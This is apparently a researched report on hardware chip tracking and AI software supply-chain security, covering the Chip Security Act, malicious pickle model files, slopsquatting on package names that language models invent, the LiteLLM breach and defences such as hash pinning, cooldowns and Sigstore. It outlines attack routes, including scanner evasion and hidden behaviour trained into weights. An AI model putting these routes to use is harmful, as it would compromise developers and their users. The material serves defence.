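Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200,000 kilometres a second. Since the signal has to go there and back, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, couldn't answer in less than 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer without its key. Someone who extracted the key could give it to an accomplice near the server, who would answer in the chip's place.

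Real networks are slower than this because cables don't run straight and equipment adds delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell apart two data centres in the same city.

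The industry has given mixed signals about whether chip tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking, says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* says Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips to protect them from theft.

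On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software infers the location of GPUs from server data and communication delays. It covers more than 100,000 accelerators. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that a program on each server collects the data and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the software can also use remote attestation to confirm that the chips are genuine. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

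This weakens the argument that tracking is infeasible. But Fleet Intelligence works only if the operator agrees to run it, and a smuggler won't. A chip that stops reporting may have gone to China, or it may be broken or in storage. Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet without moving any of them.

Reporting creates security risks even if the software can't control anything. Nvidia's records of where its customers keep their accelerators would interest spies and thieves. Attackers could also alter the program on each server, as the SolarWinds intruders did with another monitoring tool. The program's code is public, so customers can check it, and the part that TecnoAndroid describes only reads data. These risks resemble those of other monitoring software, which most data centres already accept. The SL5 draft recommends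 that developers keep their most sensitive models on machines cut off from the internet. For those machines, a visit by an inspector would be safer than a connection to Nvidia.

### A chip that someone else can switch off

A remote off switch gives someone other than the operator control over whether a chip runs. There are two main ways to build one. In the first, the chip would stop when it received a signed command. Smugglers could avoid this by keeping the chip offline, so the switch would work best against customers who had done nothing wrong. In the second, the chip would need a new licence every few weeks and stop when the old one expired. This would also work on offline chips, but if the licence service failed or an attacker disabled it, lawful customers' chips would stop too.

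In both designs, whoever controls the signing key controls the chips. A thief could use the key to a command system to stop accelerators at many companies at once, including AI developers that had never been breached, or use a licensing key to issue licences to smugglers. Attackers have already stolen signing keys or certificates from Microsoft and Nvidia, so this key could be stolen too.

Supporters of an off switch can answer that chips already depend on such a key, because accelerators accept firmware that Nvidia has signed, and bad firmware could also disable them. But operators decide when to install firmware and can test it on a few machines first. An off switch removes that protection because it is useful for enforcement only if it works without the operator's consent.

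Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the police, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users escape police access. The example only partly supports Reber, because the flaw didn't let strangers in. It is better evidence that people find ways around controls built into hardware, which is a problem for those who want to use such controls against smugglers.

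Reber's objection to hidden control is much stronger for a chip that can be switched off than for one that only reports its location. An attacker with a stolen key could switch off all of a developer's accelerators, but an attacker who compromised location reporting would mainly learn where they are.

### The Chip Security Act

The US bill has moved away from remote disabling since Foster described his plan. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In June, Bill Huizenga, the Republican who led the bill, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill.

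*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The definition is broader than the tracking requirement that press reports often describe. It includes regular inspections, declarations by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, and ping-based checks. The department could require different mechanisms in different regions, or waive the rules if they burden American competitiveness too much.

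The June text also says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. Nor does it direct the department to require mechanisms that would seriously weaken a chip's security or need physical changes for location checks. The clause itself doesn't forbid any of these features. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American policy institute CSIS, describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that weaken security or disable a chip without due process. Two years after the law took effect, the department would also have to study stronger mechanisms, including the new weaknesses they might introduce.

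Some supporters of tracking think the bill requires too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, notes that inspections need only be periodic. She argues that the inspected organisation can move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive unless inspections are random or come at very short notice. She adds that the 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement, and that stronger mechanisms might now take four years. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten more government employees and cost $12 million by 2031, which suggests that companies would do most of the checking.

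In July, Beijing objected to the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills into the defence bill, calling them a threat to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include the three bills (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). In early December 2026, the Act was likely to become law, but Congress had not yet released the final text of the defence bill or passed it.

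### How much the lack of a confirmed case is worth

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice. There is still no publicly confirmed case of an attacker altering a chip during manufacture. This is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have been likely to detect such a change.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is initially a 1% chance that an accelerator contains a Trojan, and that outsiders have found none. If they would find 90% of such Trojans, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If they would find only 10%, it falls to about 0.9%, so years without a discovery barely change it. Current accelerators are probably closer to the second case, because published inspections have covered only much smaller and older chips.

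There are better reasons to think that Trojans are rare. An attacker has to start long before the chip reaches a customer, can't correct a mistake after manufacture, and may never get to run the program that activates the Trojan. States have also found easier ways to spy. The US National Security Agency intercepted finished equipment during shipping, and the hacking group Storm-0558 used a stolen key to read officials' email. Both methods let a state choose its victim, and a stolen key leaves no altered hardware for an inspector to find.

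These cheaper methods work less well against a developer that keeps its most valuable weights on isolated machines. An altered chip would then be more attractive, although an attacker stealing the weights would still need a way to get them out. Sabotage would be easier, since a Trojan that occasionally corrupted a calculation would not have to send any data out.

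## Measurements: how common the weaknesses are

Researchers can scan hundreds of thousands of model files in a few months, but they can't examine chips in bulk because they have to destroy a chip to photograph its circuits. Large-scale scans can show whether a weakness is rare or common, which a case report can't. But the results depend heavily on what researchers count and where they look, and published counts of the same weakness can differ more than a hundredfold.

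### A map of the dependencies

Cesarano and Monperrus built their collection of 48 projects by listing the jobs an AI system needs done and asking a language model to suggest open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, showed it in use in a real product. This rule favours well-known projects whose users write about them. Their total of 11,508 packages is probably too low even for these 48, because they did not trace the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++.

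The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and their dependencies add another 309 million, so someone who carefully chose all 48 would have chosen only about a fifth of the code they run. Of the 82.6 million lines, 51 million belong to general-purpose software that every stage shares, such as the tools that run containers and monitor servers. Much of an AI developer's exposure is therefore the same as any other software company's. These counts indicate how many places an attacker could start from, but not how many of them are weak.

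Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that ordinary software defences fall short for trained models in four ways. First, repeating the training can't confirm where a model came from, so customers have to trust a signed record of its origin. An intruder inside the training cluster could corrupt the model and still get a genuine signature.

Package managers can refuse to combine incompatible programs, but nothing comparable stops a user from loading an adapter, a small set of extra weights, onto a version of the model other than the one it was trained for. Failures are also harder to notice, because a model whose data source has changed may keep giving plausible but worse answers, whereas a program with a broken dependency usually crashes.

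The last gap is in tracing what a model came from. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images with captions. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but nobody could produce a full list of them because no software connected the dataset to those models. The argument that these four gaps exist is supported by examples, and the count of dependencies doesn't test it.

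### What developers report

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 2.2 million public developer discussions from Hugging Face and from the GitHub projects linked to its models. Only about 1% contained an obvious security word such as "vulnerability", so the team trained a small language model to recognise security discussions that lacked such words. This raised the number of security discussions found to 312,868, or 14% of the total.

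The team then read and classified a sample of 753. While drawing the sample, it found that about 13% of the posts the classifier picked weren't about security, so the true total might be nearer 270,000, plus whatever the classifier missed. Fewer than 0.1% of the discussions mentioned an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so anyone relying on that catalogue would miss nearly everything these developers discussed.

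The sample contained 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution, in four groups. One discussion could contain several of each.

| Part of the project | Problems | Solutions | Solutions per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program and the machine it runs on | 945 | 369 | 39 |
| Outside packages, services and tools | 339 | 289 | 85 |
| The model | 164 | 33 | 20 |
| Data | 77 | 6 | 8 |

The last column isn't the share of problems that went unsolved, because a solution from one group can fix a problem in another. Nguyen and colleagues don't calculate that share. In one case, developers worried that an attacker could doctor an image to deceive a model, and they proposed an ordinary check on the program's input. Even so, developers had far fewer solutions for models and data than for outside packages. For models, they mostly worked around problems by rewording prompts or filtering output.

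The study defines security broadly. Its largest category, with 325 mentions, consists of crashes and mismatches between files, frameworks and machines, which many specialists would call ordinary bugs. The study also covers only open-source projects, and popular models attract more discussion because more people use them. The number of security discussions on Hugging Face rose from 487 in 2022 to 4,773 in 2024, but the site launched its discussion feature only in late 2022, so the increase doesn't show that models became less safe.

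### Model files that can run code

Unsafe model files came up as a problem 85 times in the sample. Weights are only numbers, but the program that saves them also has to record how they fit together. An older Python format called pickle does this with a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. One instruction finds a function by name, and another calls it with values stored in the file. A harmless file might use these instructions to call the PyTorch function that assembles a block of weights. A malicious file can name a function that runs commands on the computer, and Python will call it while the model is loading.

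Hugging Face developed a safer format called safetensors. A safetensors file starts with a table that gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest is raw numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker would need a bug in the loading program to run code.

Safetensors doesn't make the model itself trustworthy. Training can plant a hidden behaviour in the weights, and the format will store those weights like any others. Some models also come with separate Python files that run if the user permits it.

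*PickleBall* (Kellas and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. The rest used safetensors or other formats. Casey and colleagues (2025) found that more developers were adopting safetensors, often because an automated Hugging Face tool had offered to convert their files, though most developers ignored the tool's offers.

Far fewer files are malicious, but the count depends on the definition. JFrog, a company that sells software security, reported about a hundred in February 2024. Later that year, *Models Are Codes* (Zhao et al.) reported 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 checked, or about 1 in 7,700. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million collections of model files on Hugging Face and reported "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or roughly 1 in 27. That rate is nearly 300 times the one in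 *Models Are Codes*, mainly because a file can be suspicious without doing any harm. Some of the files that do run hidden commands are probably researchers' demonstrations.

When malicious files are this rare, even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models would raise about 7,000 false alarms among Zhao and colleagues' 705,000 models, or 77 for each of the 91 real cases. In 2025 JFrog claimed that its scanner eliminated more than 96% of the false alarms that other scanners raised on Hugging Face, and that it had found 25 malicious models the others had missed. JFrog was advertising a competing product, but the 1% example shows why the 96% figure is plausible.

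Scanners also miss real attacks. Many of them check for a list of dangerous functions, and an attacker can use a function that isn't on the list or hide the file from the scanner. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had missed, partly because the files were compressed in an unusual way. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 ways in which AI software loads pickle files and found that existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. This was a deliberate search for gaps, so it shows what a skilled attacker could do but doesn't measure the share of today's malicious files that gets through.

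### Package names that do not exist

AI coding tools have created a newer weakness. Code generated by a language model sometimes comes with instructions to install a package that doesn't exist. In an attack known as slopsquatting, someone who knows which made-up names appear in model output can register one on PyPI or npm and wait for people to install it.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often AI models recommend software packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the recommended packages against lists of those on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that didn't exist. The average was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

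An attacker needs invented names that come up repeatedly, because the attacker can find them by asking the same kind of question as the victim. The team took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared every time in 43% of cases and never appeared again in 39%.

The method could underestimate the problem, because it would count a name as real if an attacker had already registered it. On the other hand, the study counted recommendations, not installations, and a programmer who tries to install a package that doesn't exist just gets an error message.

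The models date from 2023 and 2024, and later tests ask somewhat different questions, so the results don't show a clear trend. Twist and colleagues (2025) tested how six models respond to mistakes that users make. When the user misspelled a library's name by one letter, models used a library that didn't exist in up to 26% of tasks. When the user asked for a made-up library, models used it in up to 99%. Sonatype, a company that sells software for managing dependencies, reported in 2026 that GPT-5 had invented nearly 28% of the version numbers it recommended when asked how to upgrade packages. An invented version of a real package is less dangerous than an invented package, because a stranger can't publish under a name that somebody else owns. A coding tool that checks the registry before answering should make fewer such mistakes than a model that relies only on its training data.

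People install packages whose names were invented by AI models. In 2024 the researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models kept recommending. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the instructions for one of Alibaba's public projects included installing it.

There is less evidence about real attackers. In October 2025 the company Koi Security described PhantomRaven, a campaign of 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads, and said that some of the packages had names that language models invent. One was "unused-imports", a shortened form of a real package's name. A person could make the same mistake, so the name alone doesn't show that the attackers got it from a model.

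### How far the LiteLLM attack reached

In August 2026 CloudSEK, which sells security monitoring, announced that the LiteLLM attack had potentially exposed more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines. It had obtained records of what the attackers stole through altered versions of three tools, LiteLLM, the scanner Trivy and KICS, and used those records to work out which organisations the data came from.

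The second number, 434,000, appears to count stolen files. According to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*, the security company Hudson Rock obtained the stolen archive and found 433,909 files in it. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also describes the 434,000 as captured files. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 records of pipeline runs to 2,488 company domains. A pipeline that runs every hour could leave 24 records in a day, so the number of separate pipelines is unknown and probably much smaller.

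The number of companies is better supported, but it could be too high or too low. Analysts identify a file's owner from clues such as machine names and programmers' email addresses. In one case the email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, while the machines belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many other files contain working passwords but no clue to their owner, so some affected companies are missing from the list. SOCRadar examined 2,188 organisations' records and reports high confidence in 56% of them, medium in 39% and low in 6%.

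SOCRadar also found that the LiteLLM packages can't have caused most of this exposure. Of the 2,188 organisations, 2,085 (95%) first appear in the data before 24 March, the day the attackers published those packages. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious version of Trivy. InfoStealers attributes the records to machines that ran LiteLLM, but SOCRadar's dates fit Trivy much better. The exposure wasn't particular to AI. The data included OpenAI keys for 157 of the organisations (about 7%) and Amazon cloud keys for 321.

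CloudSEK warns that its figures don't prove that every listed company was compromised. A file in the archive can lead to a breach of the company named only if it belongs to that company and contains a secret that works when somebody tries it. Some files may contain no secrets. CloudSEK's table lists 2,242 pipeline runs for Volkswagen and no secrets. Many pipelines also use credentials that expire within hours. Even a large number of secrets can mislead, as SOCRadar found one organisation with 3,459 of them in just six files.

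Some of the stolen credentials led to harm. SOCRadar reports that the EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, linked the theft of about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account to the Trivy stage of the campaign. The security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from the group. More cases may follow, since TechRadar reported that some of the credentials still worked nearly five months after the theft. Still, the confirmed breaches are a tiny fraction of 2,500.

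CloudSEK's caution got lost as the story spread. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes the attack as "impacting" all the organisations and pipelines. Reports also differ on how much data was stolen. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* cites both Hudson Rock's figure of 153 gigabytes and another report's figure of 195 terabytes, which is more than a thousand times as large. CloudSEK, Hudson Rock and SOCRadar broadly agree, but they seem to have analysed the same stolen material, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between three separate investigations would be.

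### AI servers without a password

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, has no password check. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but a user who changes a setting to reach it from elsewhere can unintentionally open it to the whole internet. Scanners find these exposed servers by sending requests to large numbers of internet addresses.

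Counts of open Ollama servers vary widely. In 2025 Cisco's Talos team found just over 1,100, according to the networking company Tailscale. In January 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported that a study by SentinelOne and Censys had found 175,000. A month later LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reported 12,269.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the servers were counted in different ways. Talos used an existing search engine for internet devices and found most of its servers within ten minutes. SentinelOne and Censys counted every address they saw over 293 days, including those of machines online only briefly. A home computer could be counted several times if its internet provider changed its address. About 23,000 of the addresses accounted for most of the sightings. LeakIX reported what its scans were finding at the time. Its figure is a more useful guide to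 how many servers an attacker could reach today than SentinelOne and Censys's total of 175,000.

An open server doesn't always lead to a serious loss. About 80% of the open servers Talos found had no model available, though a stranger could still have uploaded one. On other servers, anyone can use the model at the owner's expense, and LeakIX warns that in some cases a visitor could copy weights a company trained for its own use. The Hacker News describes a criminal service that searches for open AI servers, tests the quality of their answers and sells access to them.

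The danger is greater when a model can call tools, such as programs that run code or fetch data. SentinelOne and Censys found that 48% of the Ollama servers they observed could do this, according to SC Media. The security company Intruder found more than 90 open systems for building chatbots, in sectors including government, marketing and finance. An attacker could have changed what those chatbots did or read their users' data.

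In a broader scan, researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate, a login check that the web server makes before it answers (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). This percentage can't be applied to all AI services, because a scan can't detect those behind a firewall, so well-protected services are largely missing from the sample. Some of the services it did find may also ask for a password at a later stage.

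### Who does the counting

Most of these figures come from companies that sell a remedy. CloudSEK's report promotes its monitoring product, Hudson Rock offers its customers a search of the stolen archive, and Mysterium sells private network connections. These companies benefit from large numbers and would probably not have publicized a scan that found little. But security companies are often the only ones with access to the data, and CloudSEK and SOCRadar themselves provide some of the best reasons to doubt the LiteLLM figures. University researchers have less to sell, but they also choose what to count, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they included crashes.

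Counts of malicious packages depend on how "malicious" is defined. Kaspersky counted 19,484 malicious open-source packages in 2025, up 37% from 2024, according to Business Standard. Sonatype counted more than 454,600 new ones in the same year. Much of the gap probably comes from junk packages that flood a registry but don't attack whoever installs them. Kaspersky's increase could reflect more attacks, better detection or both.

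The main problem in measuring the largest AI developers is that scanners can examine only what is public. All these counts would be the same whether a laboratory keeps its own checked copies of packages, converts every outside model to safetensors and runs nothing that the internet can reach, or does none of this. The stolen archive, by contrast, came from inside private pipelines. CloudSEK says that large AI companies and model providers are among those exposed, and SOCRadar's table lists Nvidia, with 153 secrets. But the archive covers only organisations that ran the altered tools during a few days in March, so a developer may be absent because of good security or just the timing of its builds.

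## How software defences have held up

A company that pins its software versions and waits before installing new releases relies less on luck to avoid malicious ones like those of LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack. Other defences check where software came from or limit what an attacker can steal once malicious code is running.

### Pinning to an exact hash

Developers often specify a range of versions for a dependency, such as anything newer than 1.80. The installer picks the newest version that fits, so the same command can fetch different code a few hours later. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of each dependency and the hash of its file. The installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and rejects the file if that hash doesn't match the recorded one.

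Many LiteLLM users had no such protection in March. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, which would amount to roughly 260,000 installations in the 152 minutes that the malicious versions were available. PyPI counted about 119,000 downloads of those versions and concluded that 40% to 50% of installations took the latest release. LiteLLM said that users of its official Docker image, a ready-made container, were not affected because the image's dependencies had fixed versions.

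In the attack of 21 October, the malicious version 1.107.0 received about 49,000 downloads in 101 minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which cites the security company Wiz. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) puts LiteLLM's normal downloads at about 23 million a week, or 230,000 in 101 minutes. By this rough comparison, about a fifth of installations took the latest release, less than half the share in March. Users may have learned from the first attack, but the two download counts come from different sources, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks.

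Pinning a dependency to a version number is less secure than pinning it to a hash if someone can change which code the version number refers to, as the attackers did with Trivy's tags. A pipeline pinned to the original commit hash would have kept getting the original code.

Pinning preserves bad versions as well as good ones. If a developer updated a lock file during the attack on LiteLLM, the file would record the malicious version's hash, and later installations would pass the check. PyPI's removal of the package would stop new downloads, but not installations from a copy in the company's cache. A hash also covers only the file itself, so if a pinned component downloads another program when it runs, an attacker can alter that program instead.

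Developers also have to update their pinned versions eventually, or they never receive security fixes. Many leave this to Dependabot or Renovate, programs that propose updates automatically. Without a further rule, these programs can propose a malicious release within minutes of its publication.

### Waiting before installing

The simplest such rule is a minimum release age, which makes a customer wait for a set time D before installing any new release. OpenAI's signing workflow lacked one in March. If a registry removes a malicious release after time T, the customer avoids it when T is shorter than D, and is exposed only for the remaining time, T − D, when T is longer.

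A company that fetched the latest version of LiteLLM once a day, at a random time and without a delay on new versions, would have had about an 11% chance of doing so during the March attack, which lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes. A two-hour delay would have cut the exposure to 32 minutes and the chance to about 2%, and a three-hour delay would have cut the chance to zero. A company that fetched the latest version every hour would have been exposed without a delay, and could still have been exposed with a two-hour one.

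In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks to see how long users would have had to delay software updates to avoid them. In eight of the attacks, attackers had less than a week before somebody stopped them (recounted in Nesbitt 2026). Woodruff found that a two-week delay would have prevented every attack except the XZ Utils backdoor.

| Malicious release | Time until removal or discovery | Delay that would have been enough |
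|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | 1 h 44 min | 2 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | 3 hours |
| Axios 1.14.1, March 2026 | 2 h 54 min | 3 hours |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | 4 hours |
| Kong's network software, December 2024 | About 10 days | 2 weeks |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About 5 weeks | 6 weeks |

TanStack is missing from the table because nobody has published when npm removed the last file. A one-day delay would have stopped all four 2026 releases listed, and a one-week delay would have given no more protection against them.

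These calculations were made after the attacks and cover only those that somebody found. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) examines which projects use Dependabot's delay, or cooldown, but leaves how well it works to future research. Nobody seems to have compared projects that wait with similar projects that don't.

Delays have nevertheless spread quickly. Nesbitt counts five JavaScript package managers that added a delay within six months, and the main Python installers now have one too. Dependabot waits three days by default, but the code editor VS Code delays automatic updates of its extensions by only two hours, which would have been too short to stop most of the attacks in the table.

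A delay set in Dependabot also gives no protection when a programmer installs a package by hand or a code editor fetches one, as happened to the engineer who discovered the LiteLLM malware. PyPI therefore recommends setting the delay for the whole computer, as OpenAI had begun to do before the TanStack attack.

Waiting to install updates also doesn't help if the attacker changes something the customer already uses. Schneider (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns*, distinguishes Trivy from LiteLLM and Axios for this reason. Pipelines that used one of Trivy's old tags could get the malicious code without accepting an update. Even a check on the code's age could have failed. Dependabot measures the age of GitHub Actions components by commit date, according to Nesbitt, and Trivy's attackers had copied the original dates.

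### Late fixes and free riders

One objection to waiting is that it also delays security fixes. Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, supports waiting but warns that attackers can exploit a known flaw for as long as a customer puts off the update. A critic of Woodruff's proposal, insanitybit (2025), argues that this is a real drawback and doubts that waiting works anyway.

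Dependabot and Renovate partly deal with this by skipping the delay when an update fixes a published vulnerability. An attacker can't trigger this exception just by calling a malicious release a security fix, because Dependabot relies on a separate database of vulnerabilities. But the exception doesn't help when a project fixes a flaw quietly and publishes the warning later. In the meantime, anyone can compare the old and new code and work out what the flaw was.

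The other objection is that someone still has to detect the attack. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson complains that people who wait rely on others to install the release first and get hacked. He suggests that if everybody waited a week, the attack might surface a week later.

The record only partly supports him. A victim discovered the LiteLLM attack in March. In October, however, several security companies spotted the malicious version within six minutes of its publication, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). Such companies scan new packages as soon as they appear, and would still do so if every customer waited. PyPI took more than an hour and a half to block the October release, so most of the exposure came after the first detection.

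Datadog notes that scanners like its own GuardDog find malicious packages only if they have rules for the signs that a particular attacker leaves. Vishal Agarwal, quoted by ReversingLabs, expects patient attackers to write code that does nothing for the first month. A one-week delay would not stop such code unless a scanner or someone reading the code recognised it as malicious while it was inactive.

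Paterson would put the delay at the registry, which would hold every new release in a queue before anyone could install it. Customers would then be protected without changing any settings. Debian, a version of Linux, already does something similar, normally holding new packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition, and gem.coop, a server for Ruby packages, offers a 48-hour delay. A queue gives scanners time to check releases without exposing early users to them, but the registry would need a fast and trustworthy way to let urgent fixes through.

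### Short-lived credentials and Sigstore

Delays assume that nobody can tell a malicious release from a genuine one at first. Signatures are meant to make the difference visible.

Projects used to publish with a permanent token, the kind the attackers stole from LiteLLM in March. PyPI and npm now offer trusted publishing instead. When a project's build pipeline runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that names the project and the workflow. The registry checks those names against the ones the maintainers registered. If they match, it returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes, so anyone who steals it later can't use it.

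Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, uses the same kind of identity token to avoid permanent signing keys:

1. The pipeline creates a temporary pair of keys, a private one for making signatures and a public one for checking them.
2. Sigstore checks the identity token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that workflow for about ten minutes.
3. The pipeline signs the software and discards the private key.
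4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A project can watch the log for signatures it didn't expect.

LiteLLM's experience shows how a breach complicates the use of permanent signing keys. It replaced the key for its Docker images two days after the October attack, then switched to Sigstore's method in November. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* therefore gives customers three ways to check an image, depending on when it was published. They should trust the oldest key's signature only on images published before the attack.

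npm uses Sigstore to sign provenance attestations, which are records of where and how someone built a package. An attestation contains the package's hash, the source repository, the workflow and the system that ran the build. If a customer insists on one from the project's usual pipeline, an attacker with only a stolen publishing token can't supply it. This would have stopped the malicious Axios release, which the attackers published directly from outside the pipeline. It would also stop a lookalike such as torchtriton, because a stranger can't produce an attestation from PyTorch's repository.

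### Valid attestations on malicious packages

The malicious TanStack packages had genuine attestations because the attackers used the release pipeline's own identity token to obtain a Sigstore certificate. The attestations correctly recorded that the packages came from TanStack's repository and its usual workflow. But an attestation records where software was built and does not show whether malicious code was present during the build.

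Some reports described these as attestations of "SLSA Build Level 3". SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security levels for build systems:

- At Level 1, the project provides a record of how it built the software.
- At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs that record.
- At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing keys out of their reach.

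The project that maintains the SLSA levels says npm's attestations meet only Level 2 (SLSA, 2026). Level 3 forbids a build from placing files in another build's cache or reading the service's signing secrets, and the TanStack attackers did both. A Level 3 service would have blocked their route, but it wouldn't have corrected the unsafe workflow that let a stranger's code run.

The SLSA project has an interest in defending its own levels, but its technical argument is sound. It also concedes that reaching Level 3 moves trust elsewhere. Software projects on GitHub currently reach that level by using a shared workflow they can't edit, so whoever controls the workflow becomes an attractive target.

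TanStack could have noticed the attack within minutes with a much simpler check, an alarm that goes off when a failed pipeline run publishes a package. A failed run shouldn't publish anything, but both of the runs that published malicious packages failed, because the malware had broken the project's tests. TanStack later removed the unsafe workflow, emptied its caches and pinned its GitHub Actions components to hashes, according to InfoQ (2026).

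Another check is for independent organisations to build the same source code on their own machines, as in Wheeler's test for compilers. Malicious files in TanStack's cache wouldn't have affected a rebuild elsewhere. If the build process always gives the same output, a difference between the published package and the rebuilt one would reveal the tampering, but many projects can't yet build their software identically twice.

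The October attack on LiteLLM tested nearly all of these defences together. After March, LiteLLM had adopted trusted publishing, signed its Docker images and allowed releases only from an account tied to one office laptop, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. But it had relaxed the laptop rule in the week of the attack so that two engineers could deliver fixes to customers every day. The attacker could therefore publish using tokens stolen from two engineers, and LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the attacker's release.

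In this case, however, the build records showed that the pipeline had taken the source code from the wrong repository. Help Net Security reports that the records for the Docker image list Berri-AI/litellm, while the real repository is BerriAI/litellm. A program that compared the recorded source with the expected one would have rejected the image, but a person could easily have missed the extra hyphen. Provenance therefore gives customers little protection if they check only that a valid signature exists.

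### Signed models

The same methods work for model weights. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of a model-signing tool it developed with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool computes a hash for every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. A customer can then detect a changed, missing or added file with one check, even for a model of many gigabytes.

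After the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, a signature from a model's maker would have let new customers check the model without relying on Hugging Face's investigation, provided that the maker's signing key was not stored at Hugging Face. The signature would not reveal tampering during training, because the maker signs the model afterwards.

Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Wider adoption is hard to judge because there seems to be no reliable public count of how many popular models are signed or how many users check the signatures. The common tools for loading models don't require a signature, so most users would have to run a separate check.

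### Bills of materials

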